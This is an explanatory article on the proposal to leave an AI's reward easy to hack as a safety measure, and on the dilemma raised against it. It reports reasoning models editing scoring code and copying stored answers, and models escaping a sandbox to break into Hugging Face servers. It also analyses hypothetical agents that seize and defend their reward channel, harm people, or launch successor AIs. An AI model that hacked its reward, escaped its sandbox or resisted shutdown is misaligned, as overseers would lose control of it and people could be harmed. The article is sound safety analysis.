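# Leaving an AI's reward easy to hack as a safety measure, and the dilemma objection to it

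## Reward channels and the proposal to leave one easy to hack

Many AI systems learn from reward, a number that the training process assigns to their behaviour and uses to adjust them. Sometimes a system can raise that number without doing what its designers intended. Researchers usually try to prevent this, but a few writers have suggested leaving reward easy to tamper with as a safety measure. They argue that a very capable AI would rather tamper with its own reward than do anything dangerous. The main objection is a dilemma. An AI that does not pursue reward will ignore the chance to tamper with it, and one that pursues reward over the long run will seize the source of its reward and defend it. The measure therefore helps only in some narrower case between the two.

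### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward. The system, or agent, observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, and the cycle repeats. Its policy is the rule, usually a large neural network in modern systems, that turns observations into actions. Training runs the policy many times and adjusts it so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. An episode is one stretch of behaviour that the training process scores as a unit, such as a game of chess or an attempt at a programming task.

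In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) illustrate the scheme with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. The reward at each time step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. A standard agent picks the actions that maximize the expected sum of these rewards over the episode.

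Where behaviour runs on for a long time, designers usually give later rewards less weight. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much reward one step later is worth compared with reward now. The total to maximise is then

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

When the discount factor γ is 0.9, a reward fifty steps away is worth about half of one per cent of the same reward now, compared with about 60 per cent when γ is 0.99. A reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted value of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. The discount factor therefore determines how much an agent can gain by protecting a source of reward far into the future.

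Training strengthens whatever behaviour came before high reward, but it doesn't guarantee that the resulting agent aims at reward, or even represents it. A reward-seeker is an agent that does represent what will earn reward, and chooses its actions because they will earn it. Proponents of the safety-valve idea have mostly assumed that very capable AIs will be reward-seekers.

### The reward channel and two ways to hack it

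In the mathematics of reinforcement learning, reward comes from the environment, but in a real system something has to compute it. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, point out that this is true even of an abstract reward, such as the score in a board game, which some sensor or set of transistors must compute. The reward channel is the chain of sensors, people, code and memory that computes the reward and delivers it. Everitt and colleagues describe its typical parts: a mechanism that collects sensory data, a program that turns the data into a number, and often a way for the user to update the program. For a language model, the chain might include test scripts, a second model that grades answers, and human raters. All of these are part of the world, so an agent that can act widely enough on the world can interfere with them.

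Reward hacking means getting high reward without doing what the designers intended. An agent can do this without tampering with the reward channel. Amodei and colleagues observe that an office-cleaning robot rewarded for each mess it clears up may make messes so that it has more to clear. The robot's sensors and program count the cleared messes correctly, but the designers chose the wrong thing to count.

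Suppose a robot earns reward for every blue pixel in its camera image, because its designers want it to find blue objects. If the robot holds a blue screen up to the camera, it controls what goes into the channel. It could also rewrite the function that counts the pixels so that it returns a huge number whatever the camera picks up. Everitt and colleagues treat these as two forms of reward tampering, one aimed at the information that reaches the reward function and the other at the function itself. They distinguish both from gaming a badly chosen reward.

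Wireheading is the common name for an agent taking control of its reward channel, and it covers both the screen and the rewritten function. The term recalls a 1954 experiment, which Everitt and colleagues cite, in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains. The rats pressed the button that delivered the current until they forgot to eat and sleep. Advocates of the valve hope that a dangerous AI would behave similarly, taking direct control of its reward and losing interest in everything else.

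Reward tampering can happen without any malfunction. In a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid from the DeepMind blog post *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, the agent can push a word that determines what earns reward. The grid holds more rocks than diamonds, so the highest-scoring strategy is to push the word and then gather rocks, even though the user wanted diamonds. Everitt and colleagues state the general rule that an agent has an instrumental goal (one it pursues as a means to reward) of causing an event if it can cause the event and the event raises the reward it observes. A more capable agent meets the first condition more easily. Most safety researchers read this as a warning, but supporters of the safety-valve proposal find it reassuring.

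### The Lebowski theorem

The best-known statement of the underlying idea is a tweet by Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist then at Harvard, who wrote that no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". Bach called this the Lebowski theorem, after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. It has no proof, and the blogger Jason Kottke, who quoted it in *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, described the tweet as tongue-in-cheek.

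Handelman (2018), in *Joscha Bach, Ph.D., ‘The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence’*, shared the sentence in April 2018, crediting Kottke. On 17 April, a commenter repeated it word for word, without Bach's name, in the MetaFilter discussion *(they first learned to manipulate time to make this possible)* (2018). The idea is older, and Kottke's page also quotes a passage from Stanisław Lem's novel *The Futurological Congress* (1971) about machines clever enough to consider whether doing a task or avoiding it would be easier, and to choose accordingly.

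Kottke contrasted Bach's remark with the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In it, an AI whose only goal is to amass paperclips ends up converting the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. On Bach's view, such an AI would notice that this would be long and difficult work, and would alter itself instead.

One MetaFilter commenter replied that if intelligence worked like this, humanity would have died out within a few generations of discovering opium, which hacks the brain's reward but which most people leave alone. Another answered that nobody can point to a single reward function in the brain, whereas a reinforcement learning system has one that an engineer can locate and read. That is a fair distinction, but a reward that engineers can locate in the training code may still play no part in the trained agent's choices, in which case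 the agent is like the majority of people, who never touch opium.

There is also something odd about the word "harder". An agent that maximises reward has no distaste for effort as such, and a reader of a later essay on the subject asked whether the argument assumed a lazy AI. It can do without laziness. Effort matters to a reward-seeker in so far as it costs time or brings a risk of failure. Say that a quiet hack succeeds with probability p after d steps, that some catastrophic plan succeeds with probability q after e steps, and that either one, if it works, yields the same maximum reward at every step from then on. The hack is the better choice whenever

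p·γᵈ > q·γᵉ

If the hack is both faster and more likely to work, this holds for every discount factor between 0 and 1. The comparison rests on the assumptions that the catastrophic plan brings no higher reward than the hack, and that the hacked reward continues once it starts.

That later essay, *The Lebowski Theorem*, is part of a series that restates arguments against extreme AI risk as charitably as possible. It makes the claim in its most general form. For any scenario in which an AI wipes out humanity in pursuit of its goal, one can think of a way for the AI to hack its reward that is faster, more likely to succeed and not catastrophic. The essay's example is an AI rewarded for smiles, which critics of such a design have warned might fill the solar system with microscopic smiling faces. The AI could get its reward much faster by feeding its cameras pictures of smiles at the highest rate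 they can take, or by increasing the smile counter directly. It could also bribe a human to change the source code.

The essay also argues from consistency. People who fear the microscopic faces believe that designers will find it very hard to specify a goal without leaving some disastrous loophole. If so, designers should find it equally hard to specify a goal that rules out every shortcut to the counter. Anyone who expects them to fail at the first task but succeed at the second needs to explain why. This is a good point against that kind of pessimism, but it establishes only that shortcuts will exist. A single design failure is enough for a catastrophe, as the essay grants on the critics' behalf, while the valve has to work every time.

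### From observation to safety measure

In September 2019, a contributor to an online forum for AI alignment research turned Bach's prediction about superintelligent machines into an argument about what safety researchers should do. DeepMind had just published research on agents with no incentive to tamper with their reward, and the contributor worried that such work might remove a protection. The contributor reported "moderate" confidence in the argument as a whole and higher confidence in its earlier steps.

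The contributor began by claiming, with fairly high confidence, that an unsafe AI would much sooner interfere with its own reward than look for roundabout ways of bending the world towards its objective, because tampering is easier. The contributor inferred that an AI clever enough to spend its time hacking its reward has no use for further intelligence. An easy hack therefore works as "at least a mild safety valve", stopping AIs before they become clever enough to be dangerous. On this view, machine learning would plausibly reach human-level intelligence only if developers made the reward too hard to hack.

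The contributor then argued more speculatively from computer security, where anyone can build a system they cannot break themselves, but it is very difficult to build one that nobody else can break. An AI would therefore need to be only slightly superintelligent to defeat even the best protections around its reward, unless its designers had aligned it so well that it did not try. The contributor's most speculative conclusion was that a moderate amount of safety work might be more dangerous than very little.

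In the discussion that followed, the contributor narrowed the claim. Superintelligence results from training, the contributor wrote, so any AI that becomes superintelligent must have passed through an earlier stage without wireheading. The contributor doubted that an AI built without attention to safety would get through that stage, because it might always find the easiest hack before it became more intelligent. One critic found this more sensible than Bach's original sentence, which is about what a finished superintelligence would choose when it has the power to defend whatever it takes. The narrowed claim is about weaker systems, which might go no further once they found a hack.

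Later evidence counts against the forecast that hacking would hold capabilities back. Leading reasoning models of 2025 edited scoring code and copied stored answers instead of solving their assigned tasks, yet their successors have become far more capable. This is evidence against the idea that a model which finds any easy hack will stop improving. However, these were hacks of single tasks, and none gave a model lasting control of its whole reward channel, so they do not show what a model would do with complete control of its reward.

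### Building the valve on purpose

The 2019 argument was about leaving an existing weakness in place, but a participant in the *Half-baked AI Safety ideas thread* (2022) proposed that designers build one. The thread invited ideas that people had not had time to think through. The proposal was a "wireheading trap", an action that is very hard for an AI below a certain level of capability and very easy above it, brings the AI far more reward than anything else it could do, and has little other effect on the world. The example was carving a childish insult into Mount Everest in letters ten metres high. An AI confined to a computer cannot do that. An AI with advanced nanotechnology could do it easily, collect its reward and have no further reason to harm anyone, so gaining that capability would in effect switch it off.

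The participant immediately saw a difficulty. If the reward is too attractive, the AI will waste its time trying to reach it while still too weak to succeed, and will never do useful work. The reward has to outweigh every other option once the AI is strong enough but have little influence before then, and the proposal included no method for arranging this.

A reply in the same thread described a simpler mechanism. Designers keep the record of the AI's reward on a second machine next to it, which anyone on the network can access without a password. When the AI becomes clever enough, it enters the machine and sets its reward to infinity. It can also change a clock there so that it believes infinite time has already passed. No action could then improve on what it has, so it does nothing, which the writer compared to a heroin overdose.

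The altered clock is the more interesting half of this design because it tries to remove the future that the AI might otherwise want to protect. The infinite reward is a mistake. Any plan with some chance of reaching it has infinite expected value, so the quiet hack is worth no more to the AI than a violent route to the same record. Once the AI has the infinite reward, nothing it does can change the total, so it has no more reason to keep still than to act. A very large finite reward would avoid both problems.

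Amodei and colleagues had earlier suggested a similar-looking measure, the trip wire. Trip wires are plausible weaknesses that designers plant in a system and monitor, so that an agent that exploits one sets off an alarm and the designers can stop it. A trip wire works by alerting people, even if the agent would have gone on to do harm, whereas with the valve the hack itself is supposed to remove the danger. Amodei and colleagues warned that a capable agent might recognise a trip wire and avoid it while doing harm less visibly. A reward-seeker would have the same reason to avoid an open machine if it expected to be shut down for going in. More recent work applies the idea to the AI's motives rather than the machine, as in Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*.

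Newcomers to the field often reach a version of the argument on their own. One asked on a discussion forum why the AI in some stories turns the world into paperclips to increase a number instead of increasing the number directly. Any thorough search for ways to raise the reward would find that option. On this view, an advanced AI typically fails by disabling itself, losing interest in commands and everything else. Developers would respond with stronger safeguards around the reward, but the next, cleverer AI would break through them and disable itself too. Developers would not have to leave the reward easy to hack on purpose, because they would be unable to secure it.

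### What a working valve has to do

For the valve to protect anyone, the agent must take the hack, and it must then do nothing harmful to keep it.

An agent will take the hack only if it seeks reward, knows that the hack exists and what it would bring, and finds it before finding something worse. The route to the hack must also be harmless, and nothing in Bach's sentence ensures that. In July 2026 two OpenAI models, running without guardrails for a test, escaped their sandbox and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to fetch the solution to one benchmark task. Amodei and colleagues had noted the worse possibility that, where a human being forms part of the reward channel, the agent may have an incentive to coerce or harm that person. These risks are the best reason for designers to build an easy hack on purpose rather than merely fail to close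 one. They could leave a nearby machine unlocked, for example, so that the agent can reach its reward without going through a person or someone else's computers.

Even if a hack is easy to carry out, the AI may have to protect it afterward. The robot with the blue screen gets reward only while the screen stays in place, so it has a reason to stop people from removing the screen. The insult on Everest has the same weakness if the AI's reward depends on the letters staying there. Participants in the 2022 thread said that an AI concerned with long-term reward might remove any humans who could erase the letters.

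Two of them suggested repairs. One would attach the reward to a single combined act, carving the letters and then shutting down, so that the later condition of the mountain no longer mattered. The other would give the AI a command that overwrites its stored reward and shuts the AI down. If the AI uses either design as intended, no agent is left running to defend anything. But an agent that counts future reward gives that reward up by shutting down. If it could otherwise expect a reward of 1 at every step forever, and its discount factor is 0.99, it will not shut down for a reward below 100. At 0.999 the reward has to exceed 1,000, and the required reward grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1.

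## The dilemma, premise by premise

Critics argue that nearly every agent will fail one of the valve's two requirements. Their argument has five steps:

1. The valve works only if a capable agent takes the hack and then does nothing harmful to keep it.
2. An agent that does not pursue reward will not take the hack.
3. A long-run reward-seeker, which cares about reward far into the future, will take the hack and then seize and defend the reward channel.
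4. The agents left over, which want reward in some more limited way, are a narrow class.
5. So developers cannot rely on the valve.

### Where the argument comes from

The steps come from several online discussions. A commenter under *The Lebowski Theorem* came closest to the whole argument, dividing the cases by what the AI wants. The commenter expected training to leave an AI with some goal loosely correlated with its reward. For example, an AI trained to win at chess might fill the universe with boards covered in microscopic chess pieces, and it would have no use for hacking its reward. The commenter then considered an AI that did want reward. If it hacked its reward directly, people would turn it off within days. If it first built another AI to maximise its reward, it could keep its reward at the maximum until the sun burned out.

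Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing writer on AI safety, had posed a different dilemma in a comment on the 2019 forum post that proposed the valve. It begins after the AI has hacked its reward. If the AI wants to protect itself and its hacked reward from interference, such as an operator trying to shut it down, the only sure way is to take over the universe and leave no agents in it except those on the AI's side. If the AI doesn't want this protection, its builder will probably shut it down and try another design, which will probably still be unsafe. Wei Dai concluded that hackable rewards are not much of a safety valve in either case.

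The introductory article *What is wireheading?* makes the same distinction between an AI that stops doing anything, which could be benign, and a powerful AI that acts to keep people from interrupting it. Wei Dai adds that the AI's builder makes even the benign outcome temporary.

The two forks cover different cases. Wei Dai assumed that the AI wanted reward and hacked it, so the fork on protection doesn't apply to agents that ignore reward. It does cover every agent that takes the hack, since each either defends its reward or doesn't. But an AI that hacks its reward and then leaves everyone alone has met both of the valve's requirements, so Wei Dai's objection in that case relies on a prediction about what its builder will do next. A critic can still use the fork on protection if premise 4 fails, because even if harmless hackers turn out to be common, each one may protect people only until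 its builder replaces it.

### Harm by way of other systems

The requirement that the agent do nothing harmful has to cover anything the agent starts before it stops acting. A later comment in the 2019 thread describes an AI that can write code to an outside computer before it can modify itself. This AI creates a second AI that cares about the electric current in a wire inside the first. The first AI then burns out its own circuits, and an observer who saw only that AI would think the valve had worked. But the second AI recovers the circuits from the rubbish and devotes the resources of the universe to protecting and powering them.

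*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses a similar danger in a related proposal that uses shutdown instead of reward as the safety valve. Developers give the AI the primary goal of being shut down, with useful work as its second-best option. They put it in a fairly weak sandbox (a closed computing environment) inside a much stronger one, and place a shutdown button between the two. An AI capable enough to worry them can break out of the inner sandbox and press the button to shut itself down. A weaker AI can't reach the button, so it does the useful work instead.

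Conitzer argues that the button must really shut the AI down. Otherwise, after pressing it, the AI might gather resources to make certain that it had done so, or to press it many more times. The goal also needs careful wording. An AI that only wants to press the button might find a way to do so and keep running, and one that only wants to be shut down might blow up the world. Conitzer suggests that the AI should want to press the button and thereby shut itself down.

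If this works, no agent is left to defend anything, unless the AI has launched other agents beforehand, a possibility Conitzer also considers. The design still depends on the AI wanting what its developers told it to want. Conitzer gives the example of a model that learned in earlier training to complete every objective. It might delay its shutdown until it had finished the secondary task, and make major changes to the world along the way. Replacing reward with shutdown therefore helps with the problem in premise 3 but leaves a version of the problem in premise 2.

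### Agents that do not fit the premises

Premise 2, that an agent with no interest in reward will not take the hack, looks true almost by definition, since such an agent gains nothing from a higher reward. But people have long disputed whether capable machines with other goals would leave their own measures of success alone. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2013), Yampolskiy noted a common opinion that such machines would choose not to wirehead, but concluded that wireheading was still an unsolved problem for self-improving optimisers above a certain capacity.

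A clearer exception is the reflexive reward hack, a trick that raises reward and that a model has learned to use out of habit. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives the example of a model that tries a command to end the program early, whatever the task. This model hacks without wanting reward, so premise 2 is false as stated. But the exception does little to help the valve work, because the agent may not apply its habit to an unfamiliar hack, and even if it does, its other goals are as strong as before.

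Some agents want a particular event in the reward channel. The researcher Steven Byrnes discusses an AI that wants a person to press its reward button, and points out in the comments on *Reward button alignment* that this is different from wanting reward itself. Overwriting the stored number would not give this AI what it wants, so it would ignore a valve that let it do that, but it would still have a reason to seize the button. This AI is a worse case for the valve than either premise 2 or premise 3 describes, because it combines the indifference to the hack in premise 2 with the danger in premise 3.

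### Whether it is a true dilemma

In a strict dilemma, two options cover every case and both end badly. Every agent either pursues reward or does not, but premise 3 applies only to agents that pursue it over the long run. Premises 1 to 3 do not rule out an agent that wants reward only for the present task, or one that wants an amount that is easy to supply.

Suppose training produces an agent with no interest in reward with probability a, a long-run reward-seeker with probability b, and some other kind of reward-seeker with probability c, so that

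a + b + c = 1

If premises 2 and 3 hold without exception, the valve works with probability at most c. The probability may be lower, because an agent of the third kind may fail to find the hack or do damage while pursuing it. The first three premises don't limit c, which could be 0.01 or 0.9, so the conclusion depends on the limit set by premise 4.

How small c has to be depends on what it means to rely on the valve. A valve that works one time in ten is hopeless as the only protection against catastrophe, but it might be worth having as an easy addition to other protections. The later commenter in the 2019 thread allowed that the valve might define a set of designs with a 90 per cent chance of doom instead of 99.9 per cent, and judged this to be of little or no strategic importance. But that would raise the chance of survival from one in a thousand to one in ten. The commenter's better reason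 for dismissing the valve was that somebody would build another AI within weeks.

The useful figure is the share of dangerous agents that the valve would stop. It doesn't need to affect an agent that ignores its reward because it wants exactly what its designers hoped it would want. Agents that want reward only for the present task may count as dangerous, despite their limited ambition. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's servers did so for a single benchmark task. If they were after their score, which the incident alone does not establish, they were the sort of agent that a valve might have stopped.

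The table shows whether each of four types of agent meets the valve's two requirements. A satisfiable reward-seeker wants reward only up to a limit that is easy to reach.

| Type of agent | Does it take the hack? | Does it then do nothing harmful to keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| No interest in reward | No, except by habit | The question does not arise |
| Short-run reward-seeker | Yes, if the hack pays off within the episode | Yes after the episode, but it may defend the hack until then |
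| Satisfiable reward-seeker | Yes, if the hack gives it what it wants | Yes, as long as it expects to keep what it has without a fight |
| Long-run reward-seeker | Yes, once it can hold on to the reward | No |

The types overlap, because short-run and long-run describe how far ahead an agent's interest in reward extends, while satisfiable describes how much reward it wants. An agent that wanted a modest reward every day forever would be easy to satisfy today but would still have a reason to worry about whether it would get tomorrow's reward.

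### Two senses of "narrow"

The class in between might be narrow because few possible designs belong to it, or because training is unlikely to produce one that does. The later commenter in the 2019 thread was considering designs and the laboratory conditions around them. The commenter imagined an AI whose final goal is to maximise the current in the wire that carried its reward signal during training. Its best long-run plan is to take over the universe, store all the energy and feed it gradually through the wire. The commenter saw two ways it might destroy itself instead. It might get access to its own workings before it understood what it was or thought about the distant future, or it might care so little about the future that it ran a high voltage through itself at once. The commenter called both "a fairly small target", and compared achieving safety this way to aiming a rocket at Mars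 and accidentally hitting the Moon.

A writer more sympathetic to the valve found even fewer systems it could work on. *Wireheading as containment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that a capable AI could disable itself by retreating into a simulation of its own making. The post concedes that Wei Dai's 2019 objection "stands" on present hardware, because a system stuck in a loop of high reward has something very valuable to protect. Changing the system's sense of time, so that one tick of its clock seemed to last a thousand years, would give it even more to protect, since each further tick would be worth more to it. The post's only solution is a system with no concept of a next moment, and its author knows of no hardware that could produce one.

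That condition is much stricter than the valve needs. An agent can understand the future and plan for it without valuing future reward. For example, an agent that cares only about its score on the present task could plan hundreds of steps ahead within the task and not care what happens afterwards.

We can also learn little about what training will produce by counting designs, because training does not pick designs at random. For example, an agent could give infinitely many possible weights to reward beyond the present episode, and only one of them is zero. But zero is the weight used by a training process that scores each episode separately. The agent may still learn a different weight, since an agent with long-run aims can also score well, but zero could be a likely result despite being one option among infinitely many. Conversely, there are endless ways to cap an agent's desire for reward,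 and training might produce none of them.

There are some arguments that the class is a likely result. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* considers it quite plausible that unintended motives will take few resources to satisfy. Its main candidate is an AI that wants a high score and doesn't care whether that score influences the model the developers deploy. It proposes satiation, which means using few resources to give an AI what it wants, so that it has little to gain from harmful ways of getting it. In satiation the developers hand over the reward, while the valve leaves the AI to take it, but both need much the same kind of agent.

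Developers could also aim for this kind of agent. Redwood Research later proposed that, before reinforcement learning begins, developers instill a desire to score well on the current task that a believable promise of full marks would satisfy. A participant in the discussion of *Reward button alignment* likewise thought that training AIs to seek reward might help at intermediate levels of capability, and imagined keeping them focused on the current episode. These are proposals and forecasts, and Redwood Research had no experimental results when it published its proposal. They do weaken the argument that such an agent is unlikely because the target is small. The rocket in the 2019 comparison reached the Moon by accident, whereas developers would be trying to hit the target.

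### How capable the agent is

Premise 3, that a long-run reward-seeker will seize and defend the channel, is true only of agents able to do so. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes writes that an AI hooked on its reward button will want to seize the button and wipe out humanity "if that's possible". He expects it to become possible on the way to superintelligence. Until then, physical and computer security might keep the AI away from the channel.

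Premise 3 does not apply to a long-run reward-seeker that is too weak to seize the reward channel, but the valve may still fail to stop it. Suppose an AI earns a reward of 0.5 per step for ordinary work. It can hack its way to a reward of 1 per step, but its operators will notice and shut it down after ten steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the hack is worth about 9.6 and ordinary work forever is worth 50, so the AI leaves the hack alone. With a discount factor of 0.5, the hack is worth almost 2 and the work is worth 1, so the AI takes the hack. The patient AI would also take it if it expected the operators to leave it running, since the hack would then be worth 100, or once it became strong enough to stop them from shutting it down. An unused valve is therefore poor evidence that an AI has no interest in reward.

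Greater capability may also shrink the class of AIs in between. An AI that its developers keep satisfied has little reason to rebel while rebellion is risky, but rebellion becomes less risky as the AI becomes more powerful. Redwood Research expects that even AIs with motives that take little to satisfy would pose a high risk of taking control once they were vastly more powerful than humanity.

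## Agents that do not pursue reward

An agent with no interest in reward has nothing to gain from the valve. Critics of the valve expect many capable AIs to be like this, including AIs that learned most of their abilities through reward. They base this on how an agent with goals in the world would reason and on how reward changes a network during training.

### The chess machine and Gandhi's pill

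In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a chess machine whose goal is to win as many games as possible over its future. It counts its wins in memory and could raise the counter instead of playing. Omohundro expected that it would not. If its model of the world represents chess and winning correctly, it will predict that raising the counter wins no games and that a version of itself prone to raising the counter would neglect chess. It will therefore protect the counter from tampering, even by its own subsystems.

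The argument depends on what the machine's utility function measures. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, and the agent chooses the action it expects to make that number highest. Suppose the machine can spend the next hour either winning ten games or setting the counter to a million. If its utility is the number of games it really wins, playing is worth 10 and tampering is worth nothing. If its utility is the number on the counter, playing is still worth 10 but tampering is worth a million. Omohundro drew the same contrast in a conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), where he compared a machine whose only goal is a high counter to the rat pressing its lever.

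Reward in reinforcement learning resembles C because the agent receives it from outside as a number. An agent that maximises reward cares about the games only as a way to raise that number. An agent with a utility function over states of the world judges an action by its expected effects on the world, and treats the counter as, at most, evidence about those effects. The valve offers a higher C, so an agent that wants W has no reason to use it.

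Taking the hack might also change what the agent wants, since reward drives training. *The Lebowski Theorem* quotes an analogy for such a change from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Gandhi, who does not want to kill people, would refuse a pill that made him want to, because he can predict that taking it would lead to murders and he objects to murder now. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* applies the same reasoning to an AI that wants paperclips. The AI would refuse any change that made it stop wanting them, because it would then make fewer.

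Put formally, the agent accepts a change to its goals only if

E[U | change] > E[U | no change]

where U is the utility function it has now and E stands for the expected value. The utility function it would acquire appears nowhere in the comparison, so the prospect of being easily satisfied afterwards counts for nothing.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, raise the opposite possibility, that highly intelligent systems may change their goals to something easier to achieve. An agent would do this if it judged each possible future by the utility function it would have in that future. The chess machine would then make a high counter its goal, since it could achieve that at once. Designers could build such an agent, perhaps by accident, but it would be odd, because it would have no lasting reason to prefer chess to anything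 else.

Omohundro allowed three other exceptions. An agent might delete part of its utility function that took up a lot of storage, or make its threats believable by adding a desire for revenge even when revenge would harm it. It would also rewrite its utility function if that function was about its own stored contents, such as one that valued the time during which the stored function had the value zero. Omohundro thought designers would probably not want to build such a system, but the valve depends on something close to it, an agent that cares about a number in its own machinery.

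An agent may also fail to protect its goals because it lacks skill. According to Arbital, an agent will want to keep its goals if it chooses actions for their consequences and understands how its code affects those consequences, but it needs some skill at modifying itself to succeed. An agent without that skill could take the hack by mistake and lose its original goal. Designers can't rely on this, because they want the valve for AIs capable enough to foresee the valve's effect on them.

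### What reward does to a network

Omohundro and Yudkowsky were describing agents that already had goals in the world. An AI trained with reward might acquire reward itself as its goal, and many writers had assumed that a very capable one would. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that this is unlikely. Turner defined a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

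Turner begins with the example of a person who goes for pizza with friends after work. The taste of the pizza triggers reward in the brain, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it. These might include thoughts that seeing friends will be fun, that the pizza shop is near, and that a hungry person with a slice in hand should take a bite. None of these thoughts is about reward, so strengthening them does not create a desire for reward.

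In Turner's main example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot's network was computing at the time, such as how to recognise rubbish and carry it to the bin. Later the robot learns what the button does. It could press the button itself, but that would make it press the button more in future, and nothing in its training has given it a reason to want that. Turner proposed replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" suggests something the agent must enjoy.

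The mathematics fits this picture. Turner's argument concerns policy-gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms. The simplest of them changes the network after each action by

Δθ = α · R · ∇log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, α for a small step size, R for the reward that followed, and π(a | s) for the probability that the network takes action a in situation s. The last term gives the direction of change that makes the action more likely, and R determines how far θ moves in that direction. The network need not receive R as an input, so it can learn from reward without representing it.

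Turner argued that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want high reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals whose overriding aim is genetic fitness. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that reliably accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in its training environment, training favours agents that head for red objects just as strongly as agents that want reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known experiment in which an agent earned reward by collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

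Turner then applied the reasoning of Gandhi's pill to the robot. Once the robot wants rubbish in bins and understands its own training, it can foresee that pressing the button would make it care about buttons instead. Less rubbish would then reach the bins, so it leaves the button alone. Turner expected an AI to reach this point before it became a reward optimiser. Turner also thought people usually avoid wireheading for the same reason. They have come to care about other things, such as their dogs, and do not want to stop caring about them.

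K. Eric Drexler had separated reward from goals three years earlier in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Drexler argued that a training system is distinct from the agent it produces, and that reward guides the training system rather than being a source of value for the agent. For example, researchers often add rewards for intermediate steps to help an agent learn, and these are distinct from the value of reaching the goal. He also noted that developers keep or discard algorithms according to their own judgement of the results, so no single reward function determines which systems survive. He accepted that reward-seeking agents can sometimes serve as models of utility-maximising agents. Drexler's distinction leaves open whether an agent might come to want reward anyway, a possibility Turner argued against.

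### When reward becomes the target

Turner accepts that reward can become an agent's goal, so the essay's claim is narrower than its title. This happens most directly when the agent already acts on thoughts about reward. If the person in the pizza shop thinks "this is going to be so rewarding" before taking a bite, the brain strengthens that thought too. With enough repetition, the person will start to choose things because they are rewarding.

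Thorough exploration would also lead an agent to pursue reward. Value iteration, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate of the value of every state and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world brought a huge reward, its value would spread back step by step until the agent set off to get it. Theorems guarantee that such algorithms find the best policy under certain conditions, but Turner argued that real agents don't meet them. An agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself, so a sensible agent will leave many actions untried, including most ways of wireheading.

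An agent might still press its reward button by chance early in training, and would then press it more often. Turner advised keeping the button away from the AI until it can predict what pressing it would do. Someone who wanted an easily hacked reward to work as a safety measure would instead let the AI press the button early, before it had other goals to protect.

Turner also considered AIXI, an idealized mathematical agent that by definition chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. He agreed that AIXI would kill everyone and then wirehead forever, but he did not expect any real training method to approach it. He was somewhat more worried about training on a wide range of tasks. An agent that learns both to solve mazes and to write sonnets uses different skills for each, but thinking about reward could help with both, so training on both could reinforce it.

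Language models complicate the argument further, because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner later acknowledged that his 2022 analysis had missed this case, in which a model can already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen. By the end of 2025 he thought it more likely than before that a model would pursue reward for its own sake, though he still predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would not produce this spontaneously.

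Even the methods that Turner had in mind can produce an agent that keeps track of reward. One critic showed this with an example of two levers, only one of which gives reward. A simple network learns to pull the left lever, and if the rewards are then swapped, it keeps pulling that lever until further training changes it. A network with a memory, which receives its past rewards as input and has trained on many such swaps, changes levers after perhaps five failures, without any change to its weights. The same training method has produced a fixed habit in the first network and a strategy for finding reward in the second. Even the second network would not necessarily use a reward hack that was left easy for it, since it may have learned about levers and rewards without learning that a reward channel exists.

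### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher known for early work on training from human feedback, thought that Turner had underestimated the pressure towards reward-seeking. If a system understands the world well, it will tend to score higher by choosing actions it expects to earn reward than by trying to complete the task. Christiano therefore expected training to favour reward-seeking over time.

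Suppose a model trains on a hundred programming tasks, and mistakes in the tests for five of them cause correct programs to fail. A model that tries to write correct programs will pass 95, while one that works out what the tests will accept can pass all 100. Training will strengthen whatever reasoning gave it the extra five. Christiano argued that reward and the intended task diverge like this in ordinary training unless designers take extraordinary care to prevent it. If so, training can favour reward-seeking without the agent first finding an exotic hack. He also thought that human indifference to reward was weak evidence that trained agents would be indifferent to it, because the human brain does much besides reinforcement learning.

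Turner answered that Christiano had given a reason to expect an outcome without describing how training would produce it. When an agent gets reward for finding the exit of a maze, the update strengthens computations that distinguish exits from walls. Those computations have to represent the maze, but they don't need to represent the computer register that records the reward.

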